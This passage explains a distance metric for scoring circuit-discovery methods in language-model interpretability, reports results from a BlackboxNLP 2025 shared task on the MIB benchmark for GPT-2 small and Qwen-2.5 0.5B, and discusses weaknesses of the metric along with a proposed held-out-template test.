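Here f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges. The best possible distance is 0. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 until they included half the edges, and faithfulness then rose steadily to 1, the distance would be 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

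*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition based on MIB. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. The table gives some of the distances for indirect-object prompts, including those of earlier methods for comparison.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Edge attribution patching, average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 |
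| Edge attribution patching, corrupted prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Improved edge selection (submitted) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Scoring whole paths (submitted) | 0.02 | 0.57 |

To improve edge selection, one study resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples. The path method did equally well on GPT-2 small but was not much better than random edges on Qwen, so success on one model is poor evidence that a method works in general.

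The distance barely reflects how well a method finds very small circuits. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for only a hundredth of the range, so a method could fail at those sizes and lose almost no points. A good score also doesn't show that a task has one mechanism, since Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit would do well on both of its tasks. A simple way to add the missing test to MIB would be to find a circuit on five of its six arithmetic question templates and measure the circuit's faithfulness on the sixth.
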